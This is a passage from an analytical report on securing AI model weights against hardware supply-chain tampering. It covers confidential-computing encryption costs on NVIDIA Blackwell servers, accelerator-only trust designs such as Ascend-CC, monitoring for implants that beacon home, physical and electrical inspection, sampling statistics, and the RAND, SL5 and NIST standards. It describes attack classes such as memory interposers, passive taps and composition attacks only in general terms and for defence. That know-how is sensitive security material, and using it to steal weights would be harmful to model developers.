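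Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much link encryption reduces performance on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators. They ran each job with confidential computing on and off, keeping everything else the same. They did not test whether the protection works. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, although they also report performance losses of up to 39%.

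#### PCIe

NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the protected virtual machine, and a small processor inside the accelerator hold the keys. Gu and colleagues explain that the two agree on a master key at start-up, then derive separate keys from it for commands and data. The weights are readable inside the server's processor and the accelerator package.

Encryption makes loading a model much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the server to an accelerator at 51.6 gigabytes per second without encryption, but at 3.5 in one test with encryption and about 10 in others. At those speeds, loading a 125-gigabyte share of the weights would take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of 2.4, which matters little if the model then runs for days.

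Encryption also slows the commands that the server sends to the accelerator while the model runs. Each command took 15.7 microseconds to send with encryption and 3.45 without. One model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, so the extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without encryption. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay.

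How much output an accelerator loses in confidential mode depends heavily on the software. With an unmodified version of SGLang, a common program for running language models, one accelerator lost between 34% and 39% of its output because it had to wait while the server collected each token. A patched version let it keep working during that time. In tests of that version with another model, the loss was usually about 1% and at most 6.5%.

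Engineers also lose some of their tools, because confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the accelerator to stop protected data from leaking through it.

#### NVLink

When Blackwell accelerators encrypt the traffic between them, both the sender and the receiver need the keys, and both can read the data. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether the NVSwitches also hold keys, because a tampered switch with the keys could decrypt the traffic and copy the data.

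In the tests on four B200s, encryption slowed direct transfers by 11% to 18%. One common operation, which combines results from all the accelerators, slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%, though Asad and Grunseid report 10%. Small messages took about four times as long.

The effect on a whole job was smaller, since the accelerators spend only part of their time exchanging data. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its output on eight accelerators and 1.5% on four. With very short answers, the loss on eight accelerators rose to 14%, because the accelerators exchange a lot of data while processing the user's request, and that step takes up more of the job when the answer is short.

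Encryption reduced training performance on eight accelerators by 10% to 13%. Operators therefore have the most to gain from turning it off during training, which is also when a tap on NVLink could collect the most data.

#### The network

Network traffic can be encrypted in several places, and the choice determines who holds the keys.

The protected virtual machine can encrypt data before it reaches the network card, using ordinary software such as TLS, the protocol that protects websites. A tap, a tampered card or an altered switch then gets only ciphertext. However, encrypting at network speed occupies several processor cores. Asad and Grunseid found that one core could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second. A 400-gigabit connection carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it would need about four cores for encryption alone, and a server with eight such connections would need about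 29.

AI clusters usually use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of different machines without involving the processor. Some cards can encrypt this traffic, which defeats a tap on the cable. But a tampered card can still copy the model's weights, because it holds the keys and has access to the unencrypted weights.

Operators can encrypt traffic between buildings with a dedicated box at each end. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two such encryptors in series, from different suppliers. If an implant in the inner box lets readable data through, the outer box still encrypts it, and a tampered outer box receives only data that the inner one has already encrypted. The draft leaves open whether even this arrangement could protect a long-distance link against a state.

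Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so their low figures for inference do not cover models that run across several servers. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected virtual machine.

| What the encryption protects | Who holds the keys | Where the weights are still readable | Measured cost | Current support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model, with key release | Key service, then the virtual machine | Inside the processor and accelerators | Not measured in these tests | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with Hopper or Blackwell |
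| PCIe | Driver and accelerator | Inside the processor and accelerator | About 1% with patched software, up to 39% without | Hopper and Blackwell |
| NVLink | Accelerators | Inside each accelerator | 1.5% to 3% in long-answer tests, 10% to 13% in training | Blackwell |
| Network between servers | Virtual machine or network card | Wherever the keys are | Not measured in these tests | Ordinary encryption software; some network cards |
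| Links between buildings | Encryptors at each end | On the inner side of the encryptors | Not measured in these tests | Dedicated network encryptors |

### Leaving the host processor out

Much of this protection depends on the server's main processor. In a March 2026 draft from the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart and colleagues judged that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification rely on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and are not controlled by the accelerator itself.

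This dependence gives an attacker another target, as the attacks with memory interposers showed. Someone who breaks into the protected virtual machine does not need to attack the accelerator.

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a research design that avoids this problem. The system is for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. Only the accelerator is trusted, and the server's processor, memory and software can all be hostile. The team, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, built it by changing the accelerator's firmware, without new hardware.

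1. The model's owner agrees on a secret key directly with the accelerator. During this exchange, the owner receives a signed measurement of the accelerator's firmware and can refuse an old or altered version.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that will process them. The server copies the encrypted files into the accelerator's memory.
3. When the server gives the order to run the model, the accelerator removes the server's access to that memory.
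4. The accelerator checks that the server has scheduled the right programs in the right order.
5. Only then does it decrypt the weights and run the model.
6. It encrypts the answer for the user before it gives the server access to the part of memory that holds it.

A tap on the server's memory or PCIe wiring would record only encrypted weights, and the server would have no key for an implant to steal. An altered BMC could stop the model from running but should not be able to read it.

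The check on the order of programs deals with what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which a hostile server combines permitted operations into a harmful sequence. For instance, the server might have the accelerator copy some of the weights into the space reserved for the answer. According to their draft, current commercial products lack a defence against this. Besides the Ascend-CC method, they suggest merging operations into larger programs that the operator has already checked for leaks.

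In tests, Ascend-CC added less than 0.1% to the running time of Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. For a model with 125 million weights, it added 16% on very short inputs and 0.91% on long ones. The accelerator decrypted at up to 6.1 gigabytes per second, so filling its 32 gigabytes of memory would take at least five seconds. The tests ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial service would handle many at once.

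Ascend-CC is still far from protecting a frontier model. The prototype used one accelerator, so it didn't have to protect traffic between accelerators, which the SL5 draft also requires. Dhar and colleagues trust the accelerator completely, give only an informal security analysis, and exclude leaks through side channels such as timing or power use. Customers also couldn't copy the design themselves on NVIDIA's accelerators, which accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

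### Watching for an implant that reports home

Encryption can keep readable data from an implant, but it doesn't reveal that the implant exists. Network monitoring might reveal an implant that contacts its owner over the network. Software can look for a device that contacts an unfamiliar address at regular intervals, or a BMC that sends more data than others of the same model. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to analyse traffic patterns and search for hidden messages, as well as cap outbound data. The US government control they build on also mentions monitoring for beacons.

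The main difficulty is deciding how long a server must go without suspicious traffic before it can be trusted. The NSA's beacon in Syria first made contact "after several months". Suppose that one server in 1,000 contains an implant, that each implant is equally likely to make its first contact at any time in the first six months, and that the operator would recognise the contact. After a month without suspicious traffic, the chance that a particular server has an implant has fallen only to about one in 1,200. After three months it is about one in 2,000. If the monitoring recognises only half of such contacts, it takes the full six months to reach one in 2,000. An attacker who expects six months of close monitoring can also set the implant to stay silent for longer.

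Monitoring systems that learn what is normal from a machine's own traffic can also miss an implant that transmits from the first day, because its messages become part of the normal pattern. Comparing the machine with others of the same model helps, especially if they came in a different shipment.

How well monitoring works also depends on the network. On an isolated network, any attempt to reach an outside address is suspicious. A public service sends so much data to so many people that an implant could hide a 32-byte key in ordinary answers. Encryption also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor without the keys can see only the times, sizes and destinations of messages. Inside the cluster, Guo and Tomlinson recommend watching how programs communicate with one another, but they concede that the scale and speed of AI data centres make anomaly detection very difficult. Network monitoring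 cannot detect an implant that transmits by radio or waits for someone to collect it.

Old traffic logs may be more useful than live alerts. If an ally or another company later finds an implant and shares the address it contacted, the operator can search the logs for that address. This only works if the operator keeps the logs for years. The State Department had not kept its records of the Moscow typewriters that long.

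### Detection or encryption for each class of tampering

| Class | What repeated checks and monitoring can do | What encryption can do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Good chance of detection if the device attests and the change affects its measurements | Protects the weights if the device has no keys, such as a switch that only passes traffic on |
| Substituted component | Good chance if the operator challenges each part's identity after repairs | Same protection, as long as the part never receives a key |
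| Added device that takes part in communication | Some chance, when it answers an inventory or contacts its owner | Prevents it from reading protected links; memory interposers are an exception |
| Passive tap | Almost none, unless it sends its recording over the network | Strong protection on PCIe, NVLink and network links |
| Altered chip | Little, because its measurements and key can be genuine | Strong for a switch chip without keys, none for an accelerator |

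Encryption is a better defence than attestation against a passive tap. The operator needs both against altered firmware, because an altered device could leak any keys it holds, and only attestation is likely to reveal the change. Attestation also confirms that the encryption is on.

Neither encryption nor attestation works well against an implant inside an endpoint, a part that encrypts or decrypts the data. The implant can read the weights after decryption or copy the key. If the implant is in the circuits of a genuine chip, the chip will probably still pass attestation.

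Encryption reduces the number of parts where such an implant would work. In the earlier example of a server with 69 listed parts, readable weights could pass through 52 of them if nothing were encrypted on the network or inside the server: two processors, eight accelerators, ten network cards and 32 memory modules. With confidential computing, and network encryption that ends in the protected virtual machine, only the ten processors and accelerators should handle readable weights. The memory modules would hold ciphertext, though the interposer experiments showed that an attacker can sometimes exploit it. A design like Ascend-CC would leave only the eight accelerators.

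An operator could then concentrate inspection on those eight parts. But they probably all come from one maker and share one design, so a single alteration at the design stage could affect all eight. Placing devices from two suppliers in series, as the SL5 draft requires for network encryptors, would not help, because an accelerator has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. An operator who suspects the accelerators has to rely on limits on what can leave the building, or on examining the chips.

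## What can physical inspection and electrical measurement find?

A hidden device takes up space and usually has to touch a copper wire to read it. Inspectors can look for the device, and engineers can measure its effect on the wiring, even when the server has passed every electronic check. Both methods are mainly useful against taps, added devices and substituted components. They can't detect altered firmware, because it leaves the hardware unchanged.

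### Seals

Tamper-evident seals are tapes, labels or coatings that show visible damage once someone has opened the package. Receiving staff compare a seal's condition on arrival with its condition when the sender applied it. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tamper evidence from tamper detection, in which sensors register an intrusion as it happens and the device can respond by erasing its secrets.

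A seal cannot reveal tampering that happened before the sender applied it. It also fails if an attacker gets into the box another way or replaces the seal with a good copy. The smugglers in New Jersey put fresh tape over the original. Copying is harder if the sender photographs each seal, including its scratches and any random pattern in the material, and sends the photographs to the buyer by another route. A broken seal may have an innocent cause, because customs officers open boxes too.

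### Cameras and X-rays

Staff inspect a circuit board by opening the case and comparing the board with a genuine one or with photographs of one. Cameras and software can automate much of this. *FPIC (2022)*, which presents a collection of circuit board images for this purpose, points out that attackers can alter assembled boards after manufacture, whereas chips are hard to edit once made. Inspecting the board is therefore worthwhile even for a buyer who trusts the factory.

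A camera captures only surfaces, so it misses a device under a heat sink, inside a connector or between the layers of the board. *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance* (2022) warns that parts may also be camouflaged, unlabelled or misleadingly labelled. The visible signs can be very small. For *PDNPulse* (2022), Zhu, Shan and colleagues bought counterfeit Intel network cards and recognised them partly because the word "Delta" on one component was not embossed.

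The same team bought seven new motherboards of one model and found that two production lines had used different transistors in the same position. Both versions were legitimate, but an inspector with a photograph of only one would have flagged the other.

X-rays show parts that are hidden from a camera. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) lists missing or misaligned components and broken or fused copper traces among the problems they reveal. In a plain X-ray, the board's layers overlap in a single image. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which an inspector can study layer by layer. According to *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023), reconstructing a board's design from CT images was still a manual process that relied heavily on experts.

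X-rays exposed the bugs in the Moscow typewriters, but an implant inside a normal-looking chip package would be harder to recognise. Ordinary X-ray equipment also can't show the individual transistors in a modern chip.

### Measuring the power network

A board supplies its chips with power through a network of copper, capacitors and voltage regulators. The network's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, varies with the current's frequency. Connecting an extra chip to the network changes the impedance at some frequencies, even with the power off. Engineers can therefore attach probes to the board, measure its impedance at many frequencies and compare the resulting curve with curves from genuine boards.

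Zhu and colleagues tested this method on ten Arduino Due boards, which are small microcontroller development boards. They had five made with extra chips: a transistor that could leak information through an indicator light, a microcontroller that could erase the board's memory on command, and two logic chips that could crash the system. With probes at five points, the method identified all the altered boards with no false alarms. Any four of the points also gave 100% accuracy, but a single point gave between 62% and 91%, depending on its position.

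An attacker can try to hide an implant next to capacitors, which mask its effect. In simulations of this, measuring at a single point elsewhere on the board was at most 52% accurate, little better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better, but accuracy fell as the points moved further apart or the number of capacitors increased. AI accelerators draw large and rapidly changing currents, so their boards need many capacitors, and the results from a small development board may not carry over to them.

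The method also misses implants that don't use the board's power network. Zhu and colleagues considered implants powered by a battery or a data signal, but thought either would be difficult to build and hide. They excluded changes that affect only the signal wiring. A passive tap on a PCIe connection could be such a change unless it drew power from the board.

### Measuring the signal wires

To find such a tap, engineers have to measure the wire it is on. They can send a pulse down the wire and record the echoes. Part of the pulse bounces back wherever the impedance changes, and the delay gives the distance to that point. Signals on a typical circuit board travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so the echo from a device 3 centimetres away returns after 0.4 nanoseconds.

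In *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (2020), Xu, Mauldin and colleagues described a circuit that measures echoes from the data already passing along a wire, so the link can keep working during the test. They tested how well it could recognise one particular wire on a board they had made. At room temperature, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common) was under 0.06%. The false-positive rate rose to 0.14% when the temperature varied between 23°C and 75°C, and vibration raised the equal error rate to up to 0.27%. These figures measure errors in recognising wires, not how often the circuit missed an implant.

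The group later tested a simpler circuit against interposers, the kind of device used in the attacks on server memory. In *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses*, Xu, Mauldin and colleagues built the circuit into the memory controller of a development board with a DDR4 memory module. It measured tiny shifts in the timing of the memory's clock signal. Two different interposers placed between the board and the module each visibly shifted the timing, as did a probe touching the clock wire. The team did not report detection or false-alarm rates.

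This circuit sets its own reference when the system is first set up. If an attacker fitted an interposer in transit and the buyer then set up the server, the altered timing would become the reference. To prevent this, the factory would have to record the correct value and send it to the buyer separately from the server. Buyers can't add such a circuit to an existing Intel or AMD processor, so in the near term they would have to request it from makers.

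Timing also changed when the researchers cooled the memory with freeze spray. They presented this as a way to detect thieves who chill memory to preserve its contents, but it also means a sudden temperature change could cause a false alarm.

No measurement can find a device that interceptors removed before delivery. KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out its Battering RAM attack "without leaving any trace".

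### Filling the case with radio waves

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested a way to monitor a whole computer. Two antennas inside a desktop computer's metal case exchanged radio signals, which reflected off everything inside, so any new object changed the reflections. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through the lid at 250 positions, to a depth of 20 millimetres, and the system compared the signal with an earlier recording.

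The system detected the needle at every position when it used a frequency range 7 gigahertz wide. When the team used only 20 megahertz, which would be easier to reconcile with radio regulations, the system missed the needle at 77.2% of positions in one test. Until then, the team had left a panel of 64 small, software-switched reflectors inside the case at one setting. When they tried 50 random settings at the same frequency, the miss rate ranged from 36% to 70%.

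There were no false alarms because the researchers set the threshold at the largest difference they had recorded without the needle. That result doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm after a server was moved by lorry. A cable that shifted on the way might change the reflections more than a small implant would.

| Experiment | Equipment | What the researchers tested | Detection | False alarms |
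|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, development boards | 5 genuine and 5 altered Arduino Due boards | Added chips | 100% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, network cards | 3 genuine and 3 counterfeit Intel cards | Counterfeit cards | 100% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues, memory wiring | Development board with a DDR4 module | Two interposers and a probe | Visible shift each time; no rate given | Not reported |
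| Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, radio | Desktop computer | Needle at 250 positions | 100% at 7 GHz; 22.8% in one test at 20 MHz | None, because of how they set the threshold |

None of these experiments used an AI server, and the perfect scores come from very few boards. If a method raises no false alarms on five genuine boards, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 300 genuine boards without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

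### Why the reference limits what inspectors can find

All these methods need a trustworthy reference, often called a golden sample. Without one, interpreting images of a chip becomes "subjective and error-prone", according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). A buyer might get a reference board directly from the maker, or take one board apart and check it thoroughly. But if the attacker altered boards at the factory, the maker's sample may contain the same implant.

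Genuine boards also differ from one another. Suppose a measurement averages 100 on genuine boards, with a standard deviation of 2, and an implant adds 3. If the inspector flags readings above 106, about 13 in 10,000 genuine boards will cause a false alarm, but the test will catch only 7% of implants. Lowering the threshold to 103 catches half the implants but flags about 670 in 10,000 genuine boards. A more precise instrument wouldn't help much, because most of the variation comes from differences between the boards.

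Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the main chips on some PYNQ-Z2 development boards with recycled ones to imitate counterfeits. One genuine board had a chip with an earlier production date than the other two. One of the counterfeits was closer to those two boards than this one was, so no single threshold could separate genuine boards from counterfeits. The team solved this by keeping separate references for each production batch. A buyer using this method needs genuine samples from every batch, including those that replacement parts come from.

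Another way to reduce the variation is to compare each board with its own earlier record, as the NSA planned to do with the equipment it sent to Moscow. In the example above, if repeated measurements of the same board vary by 0.5, a threshold of 1.5 would catch over 99% of the implants and flag only about 13 genuine boards in 10,000.

Zhu and colleagues removed the main chips from five PYNQ-Z1 boards, soldered the same chips back on and measured the boards again. On the team's scale of difference, the boards' scores changed by between 2.7 and 11.4, while the threshold for telling genuine boards from counterfeits was about 100. A test with that threshold wouldn't reveal that someone had taken a chip off and put it back. The experiment suggests that a maker could give buyers a much more sensitive test by measuring every board at the factory and signing the results.

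In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to simulate the correct measurement from the board's design files instead of taking it from a physical sample. Even with no components on the board, the simulated and measured curves were 17.2 megahertz apart because of impurities in the board material. The team then added capacitors to imitate implants and scored each comparison, with higher scores meaning greater differences.

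Most boards with added capacitors scored over 1,000 against the simulation of the original board, but adding a capacitor to a neighbouring power network raised the score only from 23.8 to 41.8. A genuine board with nine capacitors scored 212 against its own simulation, so each design needs its own threshold. The buyer would also need the design files, which the maker may be reluctant to share.

A buyer with thousands of identical servers can also compare them with one another. A single altered board should stand out from its batch, even if the maker supplies no reference. This works well against interdiction of a few machines but not against seeding, because an implant in every board would look normal.

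### Looking inside chips

Finding an altered circuit inside a chip is much harder. The most reliable method destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. Technicians remove the packaging, grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. *ZTEE*, an essay by Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, reports that this can reveal even changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors.

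X-ray ptychography reconstructs a chip's structure from the way it scatters X-rays, and leaves the chip intact. It needs a machine the size of a building, and Flashbots considers it too expensive for routine checks.

Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera facing the back of the chip can show which areas contain transistors and which are empty. The image doesn't show the wiring in the upper layers or how the transistors work together. A hidden circuit triggered by a particular 64-bit number would need more than 400 transistors, which Flashbots thinks may be enough to show up. Smaller changes would probably go undetected. The camera needs a clear view, so the buyer would have to remove an accelerator's heat sink, and the makers could not cover the chip with a protective coating.

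A reference to compare against is harder to get for chips than for boards. To find an alteration present in every copy, the inspector needs the intended layout, but chip factories keep their design rules secret and their contracts stop designers from publishing layouts. Flashbots suggests that the factory could give a few independent verifiers access, but concedes that factories may not want anyone to image their chips. Even comparing a chip with the correct layout would not expose a Trojan inserted into the design itself.

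*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) tested an electrical method inside a package containing several chips, as an accelerator's package does. One chip varied its own power use at chosen frequencies, measured the effect on the shared power network and compared it with an earlier record. The chips were programmable, so the researchers imitated tampering by loading different circuits. The method detected an increase from 129 to 133 connections between two chips, and a Trojan designed to leak an encryption key.

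The comparison with the genuine circuit was statistical, and the team gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers changed the circuits by reprogramming, which avoided most of the natural variation between physical chips. The method can detect an inactive circuit, but it is a long way from a test that a buyer could run on an accelerator.

### How many servers to inspect

Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 servers, inspects 500 at random and finds every implant in those 500. If one server in the shipment contains an implant, the chance of finding it is 5%. If *k* servers contain implants, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

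| Altered servers among 10,000 | Chance that 500 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | About 2,600 |
| 50 | 92% | About 580 |

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who alters many machines, but poorly against a single targeted implant. If an attacker altered eight servers to collect all eight shares of a model, inspectors would have a 34% chance of catching at least one of them. An attacker who needs only a decryption key may have to alter just one server, which inspectors would miss 95% of the time.

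Inspecting every server solves this problem, but errors then matter more. Assume that the inspection catches 80% of implants and wrongly flags 1% of untouched servers. If one of the 10,000 servers has been altered, the buyer should expect about 100 false alarms, and each flagged server has less than a 1% chance of being the altered one. There is also a 20% chance that the inspection misses the altered server.

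The result is still useful, since it reduces the search from 10,000 servers to about 100, which the buyer can then examine more closely. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about one false alarm will remain, and a server that fails both tests will have a 39% chance of containing the implant. However, requiring a server to fail both tests means missing the implant 36% of the time. The second test should use a different method, such as X-rays after an electrical measurement, because repeating the same measurement would mostly flag the same unusual but genuine boards.

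### When a buyer can inspect every unit

Opening and photographing a server might take half an hour. For 10,000 servers that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. A company that spends billions on hardware could afford this, especially if software compares the photographs. Removing each accelerator board for a CT scan would take far longer, and every removal risks damage and gives another person access to the machine.

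Thorough inspection of every unit is more practical for equipment that a site has few of, such as the key service's servers, the network encryptors and the device that limits outgoing data. There may be a few dozen of these machines, and a tampered one could do more harm than a tampered accelerator server. Some could also have built-in tamper detection. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for accelerators too, around the processing cores and memory where the weights are readable.

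The buyer can make targeting harder by choosing at random, after delivery, which servers will run the most valuable model. Flashbots proposes something similar for chips, assigning them to buyers at random so that an attacker can't aim an altered chip at a particular customer. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 servers will ever hold the model's weights or its key, and the buyer inspects all 500 with the 80% test. A single altered server has a 5% chance of being chosen and a 20% chance of then passing the inspection, so the attacker's chance of success falls to 1%. Random selection doesn't help if all 10,000 servers run the model, or if the attacker can alter a replacement part after the buyer has chosen the servers.

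## What do standards and buyers require?

Companies that want to check incoming AI hardware have little settled guidance. Guo and Tomlinson found in July 2026 that AI data centres lacked established security standards of their own. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation had surveyed the most widely used general standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It considered them effective in the settings they were written for, but they were not written with AI training in mind. Operators therefore either treat an AI cluster like any other data centre or improvise their own rules.

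Three documents deal more directly with AI hardware, though none is binding on private companies: RAND's 2024 security levels, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST.

### RAND's five levels

RAND lists measures for each of its security levels, and a company at one level must also meet all the levels below it. At SL1, any device with sensitive access should be a fairly recent model with a root of trust. At SL2, the security team reviews every new supplier. Neither level includes a check of the delivered hardware.

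At SL3, the company buys all its work devices, including servers and peripherals, from reputable and independent makers, and avoids any that face allegations of espionage. Staff also search the premises for unauthorised devices, perhaps once a month. Careful sourcing reduces the risk that a dishonest maker has installed an implant, but it does little against interdiction, because an agency that opens boxes in transit can open a reputable maker's just as easily. The searches would probably miss an implant inside a server case.

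At SL4, all hardware has to pass an audit of its firmware's source code. RAND named network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap" in meeting this requirement, which matters most for those parts because they handle the weights. Attestation can show that a card runs its maker's firmware. An audit would make that result more useful by showing whether the firmware deserves trust, as long as the reviewers confirm that the code they read produces the firmware whose hash the maker publishes. Neither method would find a passive tap, which may contain no code.

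RAND also wanted SL4 companies to use confidential computing that resists physical attack, and noted that accelerators did not yet offer this. Later experiments with memory interposers showed that server processors didn't either.

Another SL4 measure, which works even if the hardware is untrustworthy, is a hardware-enforced limit on the total data that can leave the protected systems each year, set at a small fraction of the size of the weights, for example 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second, so the whole file would take 20 years to leave. RAND warned, however, that a thief might copy the weights at lower precision or take only part of a model, and advised companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. A 100-gigabyte copy could leave in two years under the same limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such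 limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

SL5 has the strictest hardware rules. A company at this level may use only hardware that it develops itself or gets from "an extremely reliable source". Staff routinely and rigorously inspect devices, and engineers formally verify key components, meaning they prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. This proof does not show that the factory made the chip correctly. Developing hardware internally has a similar limit, because a company that designs a chip but hires a factory to make it still depends on the factory. Google designs its own TPUs, and Guo and Tomlinson report that more AI developers are now designing chips.

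RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The hardware rules at SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between very different views of what would work.

RAND revised the study's acknowledgements, formatting and catalogue of attacks in June 2024. The "RAND SL3 Standard" may matter more. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present it at a workshop on 22 July 2026, according to the programme published by NIST (2026). RAND had described its 2024 lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a standard for SL3 would be a step towards requirements an auditor could check. If it keeps the hardware rules of 2024, a company could comply by choosing its suppliers well, without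 X-raying a board or comparing a parts list.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues built their draft on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow. They quote controls and add what each should mean for an AI company. Several of these additions are about buying accelerators.

#### Contracts

Under control SA-4, the purchase contract must list the security features the accelerator needs, including a built-in root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between accelerators, tamper protection, and memory that the server cannot read. It must also let the buyer test the hardware before accepting it. Buyers have to make these demands early, while the chip's designers can still change the circuits.

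Other controls extend the contract down the supply chain. The buyer keeps an inventory of suppliers and looks into its suppliers' suppliers, and the firms that supply those. The main contractor passes the security terms on to its subcontractors. For most of this, Thiergart and colleagues refer to NIST's general guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161. A buyer who followed that guide would have a better chance of learning about warehouses like the one in New Jersey, where strangers opened and relabelled boxes of accelerators.

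#### Tests on a sample

Under SR-5(2), the buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting the delivery. The tests must confirm that the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

These tests are better suited to finding a bad design than a tampered unit. A flaw in the memory protection will probably affect every accelerator of that model, so testing a handful is enough. But a small sample is unlikely to include a single altered accelerator, and one with a tap on its board's wiring would pass all three tests even if it were sampled.

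NIST's own explanation of SR-5(2) is broader: it describes assessments that look for evidence of tampering and mentions visual inspection and X-rays. A buyer who wants to find altered units should therefore follow the original control as well as the addition for accelerators.

#### Tamper protection

SR-9 covers tamper protection, which Thiergart and colleagues want wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data. They let each organisation choose the mechanism, but suggest that the accelerator could erase sensitive data in response to an intrusion.

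A new accelerator has an identity key, though no weights to erase. If opening the package destroyed that key, the accelerator would fail attestation on arrival, so an electronic check could reveal a physical attack. Tamper sensors would need power during shipment or another way to register the intrusion. They would also have to cover the board as well as the package to detect a tap on the board's wiring.

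SR-9(1) requires the chip maker to use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacture and integration. A buyer can write this requirement into a contract but has few ways to confirm that the maker met it.

#### Inspection

SR-10 comes closest to requiring a search for implants. It calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as radiography, materials analysis and electrical tests. Thiergart and colleagues don't set an interval, a share of units to inspect or a minimum detection rate, so a company that X-rayed ten accelerator boards a year could claim to follow SR-10, as could one that X-rayed every board.

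The original NIST control lists reasons for an extra inspection, including a change in the packaging, the factory's location or the company selling the part. The fresh tape and new labels on the boxes in New Jersey would have counted as a change in packaging.

#### Status

The draft is version 0.1 and is expected to change considerably. It lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time. NIST's workshop programme for July 2026 still described the work as "a new Overlay".

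Private companies may also need government help. The draft mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, under which the US government approves chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson clearly name the hardware supply-chain threat, including back doors in servers, accelerators and network equipment, but their recommendations are much less specific. They propose a hardware root of trust, confidential computing and "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to keep proving its identity and its right to access data.

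All of these would help against altered firmware. A root of trust can detect it at start-up, and zero trust can limit how far an attacker gets from a compromised server. Guo and Tomlinson describe a root of trust as effective against "hardware and firmware attacks", but their example is an attack on boot firmware, and a root of trust would not detect a recorder in a cable. They also write that confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's operators, but the interposer experiments showed that this can fail when someone can open the server.

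The draft does not propose any check at receipt, such as a physical inspection, a comparison with a signed parts list or a test of a sample. A buyer could therefore meet every recommendation and still install servers without checking them. NIST had run its own laboratory trial of signed parts lists several years earlier. The draft omits these checks mainly because Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the supply chain, buildings and personnel to a related project.

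Guo and Tomlinson published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The workshop held a few days before publication had a separate session on the supply chain, so NIST may fill the gap in a later document.

| | RAND, 2024 | SL5 draft, March 2026 | NIST draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Reputable makers at SL3; own hardware or an extremely reliable source at SL5 | Inventory, approved lists, terms passed on to subcontractors | Outside its scope |
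| Security features in the hardware | Root of trust at SL1; confidential computing at SL4 | Listed in the contract before the chip's design is final | Root of trust and confidential computing |
| Check before first use | Source-code audit at SL4 | Tests on a sample; physical inspection of critical hardware | None |
| Check during use | Automatic verification of devices at SL4; rigorous inspections at SL5 | Continuous attestation; periodic inspection | Continuous authentication and monitoring |
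| Measure most likely to find a passive tap | Inspections at SL5 | Inspection with X-rays and electrical tests | None |

### What sellers and buyers do

Schneier reported in 2015 that, after the photographs of the NSA's workshop appeared, Cisco offered to ship equipment to fake addresses so that the label would not identify the real customer. This makes interdiction harder because the interceptors have to know which box to open. The fake address doesn't help if they learn about the order another way, such as by reading the buyer's email, and it doesn't help against seeding.

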